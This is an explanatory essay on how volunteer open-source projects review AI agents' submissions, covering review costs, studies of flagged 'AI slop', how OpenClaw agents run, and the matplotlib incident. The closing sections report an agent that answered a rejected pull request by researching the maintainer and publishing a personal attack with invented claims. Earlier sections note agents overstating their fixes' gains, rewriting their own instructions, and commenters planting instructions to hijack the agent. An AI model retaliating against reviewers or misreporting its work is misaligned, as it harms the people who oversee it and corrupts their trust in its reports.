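# How volunteer software communities can govern autonomous AI agents

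## How open-source projects take in outside work, and what AI agents change

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy and change. Much of the world's computing depends on it, yet many projects are maintained by only a handful of volunteers. These maintainers, who can accept or refuse changes to a project's code, have always reviewed work from strangers. Since 2025 a growing share of that work has come from AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and take actions over many steps, such as writing and posting code. Some agents submit code with almost no human supervision, and in February 2026 one of them published a written attack on a maintainer who had rejected its work.

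Projects have responded with written rules, approval schemes, limits on who may submit, filters and sanctions. These measures apply to an intake process that programmers designed for other programmers.

### From issue to merge

Most open-source projects keep their code on a hosting site, and GitHub is the largest. Suppose a user of a calendar library notices that it gives the wrong weekday for 29 February. The user opens an issue, a public post describing the problem, and other people reply to ask for an example or point to an earlier report of the same bug. Nobody is obliged to fix it. A user who wants to try makes a fork, a personal copy of the project's repository (its store of code), and changes the code there. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, people don't need the original project's permission to write to their own fork, and this arrangement is popular with open-source projects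 because strangers can start work without coordinating with the project first.

The user then opens a pull request, which proposes that the project merge the changed code into its own. The pull request's page shows a description, the discussion and the diff, which compares the old code with the new. Automated tests run on the proposed change, and their results appear on the same page. The tests can show that the fix breaks something else, but a reviewer has to judge whether the project wants the change and can maintain it for ten years. The foundation CNCF hosts Kyverno, a tool for enforcing rules on computer clusters. In a post about Kyverno's AI policy, CNCF says that reviewers read the change, work out what it does, judge its correctness and security, consider its upkeep, usually ask questions and often bring in a second reviewer before anyone merges it.

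Submitting work to a project takes fewer permissions than accepting or rejecting it. According to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, anyone who can view a project can open an issue, send a pull request or comment on someone else's. Closing other people's submissions takes at least the "triage" role, which a project can give to helpers who cannot change the code. Apache Software Foundation's *GitHub roles* allows the foundation's projects to grant that role by vote to people outside the core team. Merging takes the "write" role, as does giving an approval that counts where the project requires one. Administrators can merge into a protected branch, such as the main version of the code, without an approving review. An outsider can therefore add a pull request to the queue without help, but unless the outsider withdraws it, someone with one of these roles has to spend time merging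 or rejecting it.

### Why volunteers review strangers' code

An open-source licence lets anyone use the software without paying, so a project has no sales revenue to pay its maintainers with. Some companies employ people to work on projects they rely on, and some maintainers collect donations. But many projects began when one programmer put something they needed online, and the upkeep fell to whoever was willing. Outside help adds to that upkeep. Practicing Ruby's *Sustainable FOSS quality*, an article that predates AI coding tools, describes scattered volunteers merging patches (proposed code changes) from people who did not fully understand the software, until the code became hard for anyone to follow. Contributors get credit for patches that maintainers then have to look after, an imbalance that GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* acknowledges.

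Maintainers accept this less for the code that strangers supply than for the people it can bring into a project. Pinto and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), found that casual contributors made up 49% of all contributors to popular GitHub projects but produced only 1.7% of the commits, or recorded changes. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on how passive users become active ones, then send patches, and in a few cases become core developers who replace those who leave. Cabunoc Mayes, who works with open-source communities at GitHub, calculates how mentoring could enlarge a project. If one maintainer mentors two newcomers every six months and everyone mentored does the same, the group triples each half-year and reaches 729 people after three years. No real project grows like that, but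 the calculation helps explain why a maintainer would spend 45 minutes on a careful reply to somebody's first attempt.

Projects could manage outside contributions because writing a patch took work. According to GitHub, contributors in the days of mailing lists had to subscribe, learn the customs, format the patch correctly and argue for it. This process "filtered for engagement", though it did not guarantee quality and shut out people who might have been useful.

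Signalling theory, which Rahman and colleagues use to interpret a survey of 239 people with code-review experience, explains why the filter worked. A visible sign reveals a hidden quality only if people who lack it find the sign harder to produce. A programmer who had studied the calendar library might fix the leap-day bug in an evening, while one who had not would struggle to write anything that even looked like a fix. With a language model, both can produce a plausible patch in minutes, complete with tests and a polished description, but the reviewer's work has not shrunk as much.

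Maintainers were overloaded before generative AI. Pull requests had made contributing easier than it was with mailing lists, and automated scanners were sending waves of dubious reports. In *Respectful Open Source* (2026), a developer who had spent a decade building tools to help maintainers cope describes holding back a finished fix because the maintainer was plainly overwhelmed already. Before AI tools, though, reviewers could still largely infer that a competent-looking patch came from someone who understood it, and that inference no longer holds.

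### Assisted work, autonomous work and approved bots

An AI-assisted contribution is one that a person makes with AI tools, checks, and submits as their own. The Linux kernel accepts such contributions. Afroz and colleagues report that its rules call for an "Assisted-by" tag to show the use of AI and a human sign-off that carries legal responsibility.

An autonomous contribution is one that an agent writes and submits without a person checking it first. On 11 February 2026 an agent using the account name crabby-rathbun opened a pull request at SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Manita and Amari (2026) record in *Regulating the Machine Contributor* that no human had vouched for the pull request's scope, quality or licensing beforehand. SymPy contributors soon recognised the account, which had sent code to the charting library matplotlib two days earlier, and warned others on their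 mailing list.

Maintainers are used to automated accounts. Most software relies on libraries from other projects, and GitHub's Dependabot service opens a pull request when one of those libraries has a newer version. The request usually changes a version number in a list. Maintainers consent to this one narrow task by switching the service on before it submits anything. They know what its requests will look like and can switch it off again. The agent at SymPy had no such consent, and there was no obvious limit to what it might submit.

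Many contributions fall between assisted and autonomous work and are harder to classify. Manita and Amari distinguish "AI-generated" contributions, in which a model produces the substance and a person reviews and submits it, from "semi-autonomous" ones, in which an agent carries out a multi-step task and a person decides whether to submit the result. In both cases, the value of the person's involvement depends on how carefully they check the work. Someone who submits a model's output unread adds no more judgement than an unattended agent would. The maintainer often has to guess whether the person checked it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, 2026) found that contributors disclosed AI use in only 14% of the pull requests that maintainers had flagged as AI slop, meaning low-value AI-generated material produced in quantity.

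### How an OpenClaw agent works

The agent at SymPy ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI agents that spread rapidly in early 2026. An agent's operator, the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it, installs OpenClaw on a computer or rented server and chooses a language model to drive the agent. A program called the Gateway stays running and connects the model to everything else.

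A language model on its own only produces text. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes a loop in which the model receives a prompt and produces a request to use a tool. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which produces the next request. OpenClaw's documentation lists built-in tools that read, write and edit files and run commands. Running commands matters most here because, with suitable credentials, it lets a program copy a repository, run its tests and send code to GitHub much as a programmer would.

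The model keeps no memory between sessions, so the agent relies on plain text files in its workspace, which the software places in the prompt or the agent reads when it starts. Separate files hold operating instructions, a description of the operator, long-term memory and daily logs. Another file, SOUL.md, sets the personality. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* instructs the agent to "have opinions" and to disagree, and also to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for. OpenClaw's template for operating instructions is somewhat more permissive. It allows the agent to commit and push its own changes unasked, which means recording them and uploading them to a repository.

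These files guide the model but don't block any action, although an operator can separately restrict which tools the agent may use. The agent can also edit the files. In the two-week experiment reported in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), agents could rewrite every file in their workspace, including their own instructions. An operator who wrote a mild personality on the first day cannot assume that the same text still applies a month later.

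A scheduler lets the agent work while nobody is talking to it. In the version that Shapira and colleagues used, a "heartbeat" prompted the model every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, and other jobs ran at set times. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, heartbeats have since become part of the general system of scheduled jobs, and new installations still run a check every 30 minutes by default. The schedule is kept outside the model and, according to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, survives a restart of the software.

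Finally, the agent needs accounts, typically an email address and a GitHub login. It could then handle the leap-day bug from start to finish. A scheduled job starts the agent, which searches the calendar library's open issues, makes a fork, writes a fix, runs the tests and opens a pull request. It records its work in its memory file, and a later job checks for the reviewer's reply. The fork-and-pull arrangement itself does not require a person on the submitting side.

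How much of this agents do alone is less clear than some accounts suggest. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a web page from a research group at Northeastern University, describes how its agents installed email software and documented the set-up: "Nobody told them how. They figured it out." But a paper by Shapira and colleagues on the same group of agents reports that setting up email took significant human help, people initiated most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. Even when told to act autonomously, the agents rarely used the scheduler to pursue a goal and tended to ask for instructions instead. This evidence comes from six agents running on two models of early 2026, so it may understate what newer models do. Still, when an agent appears to have acted by itself, it is worth asking what standing instructions its operator had given it.

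### What the rules assume about a contributor

Contribution rules assume that someone can be held to them. Many projects ask for a contributor licence agreement, a contract giving the project rights in the code, or a Developer Certificate of Origin, a signed statement that the contributor is entitled to submit the code. An agent can add the required line of text, but, as Manita and Amari point out, it has no legal standing to give a warranty and cannot make good any harm. Every agent has an operator who could answer for it, so a message on SymPy's mailing list slightly overstated the problem when it concluded that in such a case "no human will be held accountable". But a pull request need not say who the operator is, and a volunteer has little reason to rely on a promise from an unknown person.

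Reviewers also expect the author to be able to explain the work. When a reviewer asks why the fix changes the year calculation rather than the weekday table, the answer used to show whether the author had understood the problem. Some projects now state this expectation explicitly. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) quotes the rule of Storybook, a tool for building user interfaces, that "a real person must be behind every issue and pull request". An agent will also answer the reviewer's question, and may do so correctly. But the answer comes from the same model as the code, so it is weak evidence that any person has understood either, and the reviewer has to check the answer as well as the code.

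Feedback on a patch is supposed to teach the contributor. Mistakes in a newcomer's patch once showed a mentor where the newcomer was confused, and some of the mentors whose emails Afroz and colleagues analysed strongly regret losing that insight. One wrote that reviewing now seemed like "free work for robots to validate their code". An OpenClaw agent can write a correction into its memory file, but this does not help other operators' agents. Nor does it give the project a future maintainer, unless the project is willing to give an agent that authority.

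Codes of conduct set rules for how participants treat one another, with sanctions ranging from a warning to a ban. These sanctions work because most contributors want to stay welcome or protect their reputation. GitHub lists visibility and career benefits among the usual reasons for contributing. An agent has no career, and its operator loses little by replacing a banned account with a new one, unless the old account can be traced to the operator's own name.

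Most of the reviewers Rahman and colleagues surveyed were still willing to review AI-authored code if the change was limited in scope, there was evidence of testing, the contributor was responsive, and someone identifiable would maintain the code after it was merged. These are survey answers, and the same people may behave differently with forty requests waiting. An agent that runs every half-hour can easily be responsive, but to meet the last condition it needs an operator who is willing to be named and to stay involved.

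## What it costs to review agents' submissions

Maintainers spend time reading, testing, discussing and deciding on a submission whether or not they accept it. Simple arithmetic shows when that time is well spent and when a team falls behind.

### When a submission repays its review

Let *r* be the review cost of a submission in minutes, *p* the probability that maintainers accept it, and *v* the value of an accepted change, counted as the maintainer time it saves. On average, a submission helps the project only if

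*p* × *v* > *r*

Suppose a review takes 30 minutes and an accepted change saves 120 minutes. The project breaks even when it accepts one submission in four, because 30 ÷ 120 = 0.25. A team with 600 minutes a week can review 20 submissions, and it saves time overall only if it accepts more than five of them.

| One week's reviewing | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 20 | 20 |
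| Changes accepted | 8 | 2 |
| Minutes saved | 960 | 240 |
| Minutes spent | 600 | 600 |
| Balance | +360 | −360 |

The queue grows whenever weekly arrivals multiplied by *r* exceed the team's capacity. Thirty submissions a week need 900 minutes, so a team with 600 minutes leaves ten unread each week. After 12 weeks, a new arrival waits behind 120 others, which is six weeks' work. The acceptance rate doesn't change how fast the queue grows, though accepting more submissions gives the project more useful changes. Accepted changes don't necessarily free up time for reviewing, because they may do work that no maintainer would have done that month.

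Bad submissions do more harm when reviewers cannot tell them from good ones. In a hypothetical case, the same team used to receive 16 submissions a week from people and accept 40% of them, spending 480 minutes to save 768. Agents then add 24 a week, of which the team would accept 10%. If reviewers take submissions in random order, they get through about eight from people and 12 from agents, accept four or five in all, and spend 600 minutes to save 528. Half of the people's submissions now have to wait, although they are as good as before.

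In this version of the model, rejecting a submission takes 30 minutes, the same as accepting one. If maintainers could reject unwanted work in five minutes and spend 30 only on what they accept, the average review at *p* = 0.1 would take 7.5 minutes and save an expected 12. The team would save time overall and could handle 80 submissions a week. The benefit of reviewing therefore depends heavily on how quickly maintainers can recognise a submission that the project does not want.

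### Extractive contributions

LLVM, a collection of compiler components that many programming languages rely on, applies nearly the same test. According to LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy*, a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time needed to review it. The policy calls contributions that fail this test "extractive", a term from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*. Eghbal's definition compares the marginal cost of reviewing and merging a contribution with its marginal benefit to the people who produce the software. A reviewer cannot know either amount before starting, so the model needs a probability.

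The policy advises contributors to make a change smaller or simpler, which lowers *r*, or more useful, which raises *v*. It gives the example of a pull request that included a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimisation preserves a program's meaning. Such evidence makes acceptance more likely and saves the reviewer some checking. LLVM does not quantify any of this and leaves the judgement to its maintainers. When a pull request is clearly not on track to be merged, they can label it "extractive" so that other reviewers can spend their time elsewhere.

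Before language models, LLVM's maintainers would often review anything a stranger sent, because sending it suggested that the person might stay. To include this in the model, let *q* be the chance that a newcomer becomes a lasting contributor and *w* the value of their later work. The condition becomes *p* × *v* + *q* × *w* > *r*. If one newcomer in a hundred eventually gives the project 50 hours, that chance is worth 30 minutes per submission, enough to justify the whole review even when the patch is useless. An unattended agent offers no such prospect unless its operator takes an interest in the project. A mediocre patch that would be worth reviewing from a student can therefore be extractive from an agent.

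Nuisance contributions are older than AI. LLVM handled them without a formal rule until their volume rose during 2025, according to *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the commit message that introduced its policy.

### Whether reviewer time is a commons

Someone who sends unchecked output has little reason to apply LLVM's test, because other people bear the burden when the output fails it. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) argue in *AI Slop and the Software Commons* that this creates a tragedy of the commons. In Garrett Hardin's 1968 example, each herder gains by adding cattle to a shared pasture, but everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage from overgrazing, so herders who each act sensibly for themselves end up ruining it.

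Baltes and colleagues treat reviewers' time and expertise as a commons that can be overused. The contributor finishes sooner and gains a longer public record of contributions, but this makes more work for the reviewer and for the maintainer who later has to trace a fault that the reviewer missed. They cite one team whose six reviewers faced 30 pull requests a day, which would take each reviewer two and a half hours daily at half an hour per request. The example comes from 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts that the same researchers analysed in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026). They chose discussions in which developers used the phrase "AI slop", so the posts show what people complain about but not how common the problem is.

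Economists usually call something a common-pool resource if one person's use leaves less for others and it is difficult to keep people out. Reviewer time meets the first condition, but open-source code doesn't, because a million people can copy it without using it up. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about shared AI resources, where taking information uses no resources but providing it still takes many. Andrew Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, describes the shortage of reviewer time at Apache DataFusion, a query engine that programmers build into data systems. Newcomers' pull requests take up so much of Lamb's time that established contributors often wait weeks for a reply, and the project's larger plans advance more slowly than Lamb would like.

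A project can keep people out more easily than the comparison with a pasture suggests. GitHub lets a project limit how many pull requests an outsider has open, or turn pull requests off. Projects stay open because these restrictions would also turn away newcomers they want.

Contributors also differ from Hardin's herders in how much they stand to lose. A herder who helps to ruin the pasture goes hungry with everyone else, which gives herders a reason to agree on limits. But an operator whose agent sends patches to 20 projects can lose access to one of them and hardly notice. The operator is more like a factory that discharges waste into a river from which it takes no water. Baltes and colleagues recognise this when they call review cost an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. They base their proposals on Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that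 agreed on limits and enforced them. Ostrom's approach suits regular contributors, who can help to write the rules and have reasons to keep them, but for passing agents a project needs limits that work without the operator's goodwill.

The commons model fits DataFusion's test servers better than it fits the project's reviewers. Projects at the Apache Software Foundation run their automated tests on shared GitHub computing capacity. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that on some days that autumn, tests took more than seven hours to start. DataFusion then moved the tests to each contributor's own fork, where they used that contributor's computing allowance, and the wait fell to minutes. A project cannot shift reviewing to contributors as completely, but it can ask them to test and explain a change before anyone else looks at it.

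### How many submissions maintainers flag

Raskin, with Xavier Devroey and Benoît Vanderose at the University of Namur, made the most direct count of unwanted AI submissions. They searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. Maintainers often rename or label such pull requests, so the researchers looked for terms such as "slop", "ai junk" and "ai spam" in titles and labels. They found 1,959 matches and, after checking them manually, removed 173 that had nothing to do with low-value AI work. The remaining 1,786 pull requests were in 76 repositories and were opened between July 2024 and July 2026.

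Maintainers flagged very few pull requests until the autumn of 2025. They flagged 13 of those opened that September and 50 of those opened in October, then fewer towards the end of the year. The count reached 62 in January 2026 and peaked at 342 in May, when 14 repositories had their first flagged pull request. It was 327 in June and 335 in July, so the rise had levelled off by the time the data ended.

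Of the 1,786 flagged pull requests, 11 were merged, 27 were still open, and 1,748 (97.9%) were closed without a merge. Maintainers closed nine in ten of these 1,748, and bots or their authors closed the rest. Half of the 1,748 were closed within about six and a half hours, but a slow minority raised the average to 3.25 days. The typical flagged pull request changed 37 lines in two files and received one comment.

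These closure times record how long a pull request stayed open, not how long anyone worked on it. At five minutes each, the whole set would have taken maintainers about 150 hours over two years; at 30 minutes each, it would have taken nearly 900. The pull requests' small size and sparse discussion suggest that five minutes is closer for most of them. The merge rate of below 1% also can't be used as *p* in the model. Raskin compares it with the 84.73% that an older study found for pull requests before AI tools, but maintainers generally apply the slop label to work they have decided not to take. The rate therefore doesn't show how often maintainers accept work that an agent wrote.

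The total is a lower bound because the search could find only projects that use this vocabulary on GitHub. It missed unwanted submissions that maintainers closed without a label or called only "spam". Some submissions also disappear altogether, as seven of the 1,786 did between collection and manual coding. The researchers could check how many of their matches were wrong, but not how many submissions they had missed. A maintainer can also mistake a beginner's own poor work for a model's, which inflates the total. Because "AI slop" became a popular phrase during the same period, part of the rise may reflect new labelling habits.

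Two repositories supplied about 42% of the data. Hugging Face's transformers, a library for running AI models, had 454 flagged pull requests, and click, a library for building command-line programs, had 291. Without them, 1,041 remain, the share closed unmerged falls only to 96.5%, and the median closing time stays at six and a half hours. The findings on closure therefore do not depend on these two projects, but the totals do, and the monthly figures could change noticeably if either team labelled more or less consistently. Most affected repositories had fewer than five flagged submissions in two years, or about two hours' work even at 30 minutes each. Raskin concludes that the problem may be less severe across open source than it looks to maintainers of the hardest-hit projects, though those maintainers have good reason to feel overwhelmed.

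### Volume across whole projects

Labels miss the submissions that nobody marks, so Afroz and colleagues looked at all the pull requests and issues in 294 widely used projects, more than two million. They fitted a statistical model to weekly activity in 2023 and 2024, projected it through 2025, and compared the projection with actual activity. Weekly pull requests were 6.8% above the forecast, or about 520 more a week and 27,000 more over the year. The share that projects merged was 1.06% below the forecast. Among people who contributed to a project only once, that share was 18.18% below the forecast, a difference of about nine percentage points.

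The 520 extra pull requests a week were spread unevenly across the projects. Kibana, data exploration software made by the company Elastic, averaged 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025. An even spread would have given each project fewer than two extra a week, or less than an hour of reviewing at 30 minutes each.

Most of the increase came from recurring contributors, who accounted for about 497 of the 520 extra pull requests. One-time contributors accounted for about 25. "Recurring" here means anyone with more than one submission to a project, so it includes both a trusted developer who now works faster with AI and an account that sends a dozen patches in an afternoon. Projects also turned down far more of the one-time contributors' work than before.

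Afroz and colleagues did not observe who used AI, so their figures would also reflect anything else that changed on GitHub in 2025. They tested their method by pretending that the change had come in January 2024. The test found no false effect for pull requests, which supports the main result, but it found one for issues, so the issue figures are less reliable. The percentages are also rough estimates, since the merge share fell by more among one-time contributors and among recurring contributors than it did overall. This can happen when each figure comes from its own forecast. The data end in December 2025, before OpenClaw agents spread.

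In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, published in October 2026, 77.8% of the 239 respondents reported more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. Respondents also said whether they would accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated tests. For refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does, 52.3% were likely to accept a person's change and 19.7% an AI-generated one. For documentation, the shares were 85.4% and 66.9%.

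Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the extra work reviewers take on when a pull request looks finished but leaves its purpose, scope, testing or ownership unclear. In the model, this debt raises *r*. Their survey probably overstates the penalty for AI authorship, as they acknowledge, because the question about AI always came second and referred specifically to human explanation. They also cite a study of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, which shows a modest increase in review work. Human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

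According to Lamb, the DataFusion project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request there each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Several accounts sent work to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and some submitted over 500 pull requests. At 30 minutes each, reviewing the 200 pull requests added to DataFusion's backlog would take 100 hours. The backlog was still growing in December, despite new limits on how many open pull requests an outsider could have.

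Some submissions probably take longer than half an hour to review. Lamb describes one proposal that began with more than 1,200 changed lines of code and tests and shrank to 191 before the project merged it. The reviewer's requests produced most of that improvement, so the project got a good change, but much of its design took up review time. Lamb infers AI use from the pattern of submissions rather than measuring it. However, the account counts and queue lengths are public, and the volume of submissions strains review capacity whoever wrote the code.

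### How good agents' code is

Maintainers merge a great deal of code that agents write. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 pull requests to files that configure servers, networks and access rights. Some came from developers' or bots' accounts but had traces of an AI agent in their commits. Projects merged 87.4% of these, compared with 78.9% of pull requests from people. At an 87.4% acceptance rate, reviews that took 100 minutes each would still save time overall if each accepted change saved 120 minutes.

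The advantage disappears in comparisons within a single repository, where projects merged the same group of agent submissions 4 percentage points less often than people's. The overall advantage probably arises because developers use agents most in repositories that accept nearly everything. Agents that openly identified themselves did worse, with a merge rate 8.4 points below people's for the same type of change in the same repository. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an even closer comparison by Watanabe and colleagues, who found that projects merged pull requests made with the coding agent Claude Code less often than those the same developers wrote themselves in the same projects.

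Agents' lower acceptance rate does not necessarily mean their code is worse. Barrak and colleagues paired 2,645 agent pull requests with human ones from the same repositories and looked for six signs of wasteful configuration, such as oversized servers. They found new ones in 10.4% of the agents' changes and 10.3% of the humans'. This narrow test did not cover correctness or security. Agents' pull requests were also about four times as large, so they could take more work to review even if their quality were equal.

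Many merges in such datasets involve no volunteer judging a stranger's work. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), researchers inspected 364 merged agent pull requests by hand and found no visible exchange of feedback and no edit by a reviewer in 288 of them (79.1%). *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that, among agent pull requests that received any review, 57.63% had only other agents as reviewers. When a developer asks an agent for a change to a personal project and merges it after a glance, the merge counts as a success in the statistics. Such a review takes almost no effort and reveals little about how a volunteer team should treat an unknown agent.

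Projects accept far more submissions from agents they are familiar with. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 attempts by agents to make software run faster. Projects merged 57% of the attempts that reached a decision, but the rate was only 31–37% for agents with little or no record in a repository, compared with 70% for those with an established record. For an unfamiliar agent, about a third is therefore a better estimate than 57%, and it would still be above the 25% threshold in the worked example.

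It clears the threshold only if an accepted change delivers its full value. Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged fixes that had also changed a test. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three fell short of what the agent had claimed, and nine gave no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that its tests did not cover. If only 60% of accepted changes save their 120 minutes and the rest save nothing, the average saving drops to 72 minutes and the break-even acceptance rate rises from 25% to about 42%. Thirty fixes of one kind are too few to establish the real percentage, but they show that counting merges can overstate the value of agents' work. The re-runs supported maintainers' rejections more often than their acceptances. Of 23 rejected fixes that the researchers managed to re-run, only six did what the agent had claimed, though this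 was a rougher test on workloads that agents had mostly built themselves.

Pull requests with more human involvement are also merged more often. Git, the software that tracks changes to code, records the author of each change and the person or program that committed it to the project's history. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) uses these records to group pull requests by how much a person took part. The merge rate was about 48% when an agent wrote and committed the code, 64% when an agent wrote it and a person committed it, and 82% when a person did both. The order was the same among pull requests with similar numbers of commits. People may give more attention to changes they already know the project wants, so the gap does not prove that their checking improved the code.

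Passing automated tests is limited evidence of a patch's quality. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to judge 296 AI-written patches for three established Python projects. The maintainers would have refused about half of the patches that passed the tests, as The Decoder reported. They also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged and would have accepted only 68% of them, so some of the refusals reflect disagreement among reviewers. METR scaled its results to allow for this. The results, published in March 2026, cover models older than those behind the autumn's submissions.

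Averages also hide how much agents' submissions vary in the work they cause. The difficult ones can cancel out the value a project gets from the easy ones. Of the 33,707 submissions covered in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), 28.3% merged at once. Others turned into long exchanges, and agents frequently abandoned them when a reviewer asked for changes that involved judgement. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' merged work was accepted faster on average than people's, but pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than people's did.

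### Better patches and the remaining queue

Some maintainers now find that the benefits of AI contributions clearly outweigh the work of reviewing them. Miguel de Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests sent to SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for building terminal programs. The early AI fixes that de Icaza found in people's forks patched over symptoms and weren't worth merging, but over the past year the fixes have become roughly right. Users who once sent a bug report, which de Icaza might not find an evening to deal with, now send a detailed proposal. Even a flawed proposal shows that somebody met a real problem and offers a place to start.

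De Icaza also saves review time by running AI review tools from two companies before reading a patch line by line. The tools regularly find design flaws and side effects that would take hours to trace by hand. De Icaza pays for them personally, which other maintainers may not be able to afford. The tools also have risks. At DataFusion, Lamb has seen maintainers approve changes seemingly because a coding agent had approved them, and thinks the code is worse as a result. Baltes and colleagues add that a reviewer has to check an AI tool's comments, which can take longer than reviewing the change without the tool.

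SwiftTerm and DataFusion differ in size, but their maintainers both value contributors who use the software. De Icaza welcomes AI-assisted patches to SwiftTerm because they come from people who use the library and ran into the bug. At DataFusion, Lamb now puts pull requests from actual users first, since they know which changes would help and have a reason to see them through. Much of the agents' code that he rejects is correct but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. An operator who tells an agent to find and fix bugs in open-source projects may get competent patches, but they won't have come from a user who needed the fix.

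Better models should raise the acceptance rate, but they won't shorten the queue unless they also reduce the number of submissions or the time each one takes to review. This is already happening with security reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl and closed its bug bounty in January 2026 because of AI-generated reports, said in October that invented vulnerabilities had largely disappeared. But accurate reports kept arriving in high volume, often repetitive and hundreds of lines long, as Baltes and colleagues recount. Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable" after different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs. A second accurate report of a bug usually doesn't help the maintainers, but somebody still has to read enough of it to recognise the duplicate.

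## The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, after he rejected its pull request. Programmers download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. The agent used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, the same account that sent code to SymPy, and signed its blog posts MJ Rathbun.

### Pull request 31132

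On 10 February the agent opened pull request 31132, which proposed a small speed improvement. In several places matplotlib combined lists of numbers with a function that interleaves their values in memory. Copying each list as one block is faster, but it is safe only when the lists have matching dimensions. In *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a blog post dated the next day, the agent reported finding three places where the swap was safe. It measured a 36% drop in running time, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

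Shambaugh closed the pull request. The account's website described an AI agent, and he wrote that "this issue is intended for human contributors". According to Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, matplotlib's policy requires a person in the loop for any new code who can show that they understand the change. The issue was also labelled "Good first issue", as Willison (2026) noted in a link post of the same title. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and left it for a beginner. Describing and benchmarking it took him longer than making the change would have, and he considers that effort wasted on an agent that will not stay with the project.

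The maintainers later decided that the speed-up depended too much on the machine and was not worth having, so they would not have merged the patch from anyone. One reader of Shambaugh's blog objected that a beginner who wrote the patch would also have wasted an evening, and that a technical rejection would have avoided the quarrel. But the maintainers reached this conclusion only in later discussion, and a beginner could at least have learned something from it.

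### The attack and the replies

According to its own log, the agent searched GitHub for Shambaugh's past work and found at least seven performance improvements that matplotlib had merged. It picked one with a 25% speed-up to compare with its own 36%. Then it wrote a post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and put it on its website. It added "Judge the code, not the coder" when it linked to the post from the closed pull request.

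In the post, the agent claimed that Shambaugh felt threatened by an AI that could do his work and that he was trying to "protect his little fiefdom". It described his decision to close the pull request as prejudice. Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as fact and used personal information it had found elsewhere online to argue that he was "better than this". The comparison of speed-ups was irrelevant, because he had not rejected the patch for being too slow. In its log, the agent listed "Research is weaponizable" as one of its lessons. Its next steps included possibly appealing to other matplotlib maintainers and collecting future incidents to support a case for AI contributors' rights.

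Other matplotlib developers replied in the thread. Jody Klymak remarked that AI agents were now doing "personal takedowns", and Tim Hoffmann urged the agent to behave and to try to understand the project's AI policy, according to The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026). Shambaugh wrote a long reply, mostly for future agents that might read the page. He told the agent that it should have asked for an explanation, and that whoever had deployed it was responsible for its conduct. He wrote that personal attacks like these would normally bring an immediate ban, but he held off because the situation was new.

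An apology posted on Wednesday 11 February began "I crossed a line" and admitted a breach of the project's code of conduct. The Register could not tell whether the agent or its operator had written it. By then the dispute was attracting many visitors, some of whom tried to hijack the agent by planting instructions in their comments. The maintainers eventually locked the thread, according to NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*.

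The agent kept sending code to other projects. Six days after the attack, its operator issued an anonymous statement. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account stopped posting. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, so there would still be a public record.

### How the operator had set the agent up

The operator called the agent a kind of social experiment to find out whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw in a virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept it away from the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent did.

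According to the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the agent's task was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and open pull requests. The operator told it to create and manage its own scheduled jobs for almost everything, from discovering repositories to responding to issues. The operator also told it to blog frequently about its work and its dealings with people on GitHub, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages.

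The operator supervised the agent only through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, the agent passed on the criticism it was receiving, and the operator told it "you should act more professional".

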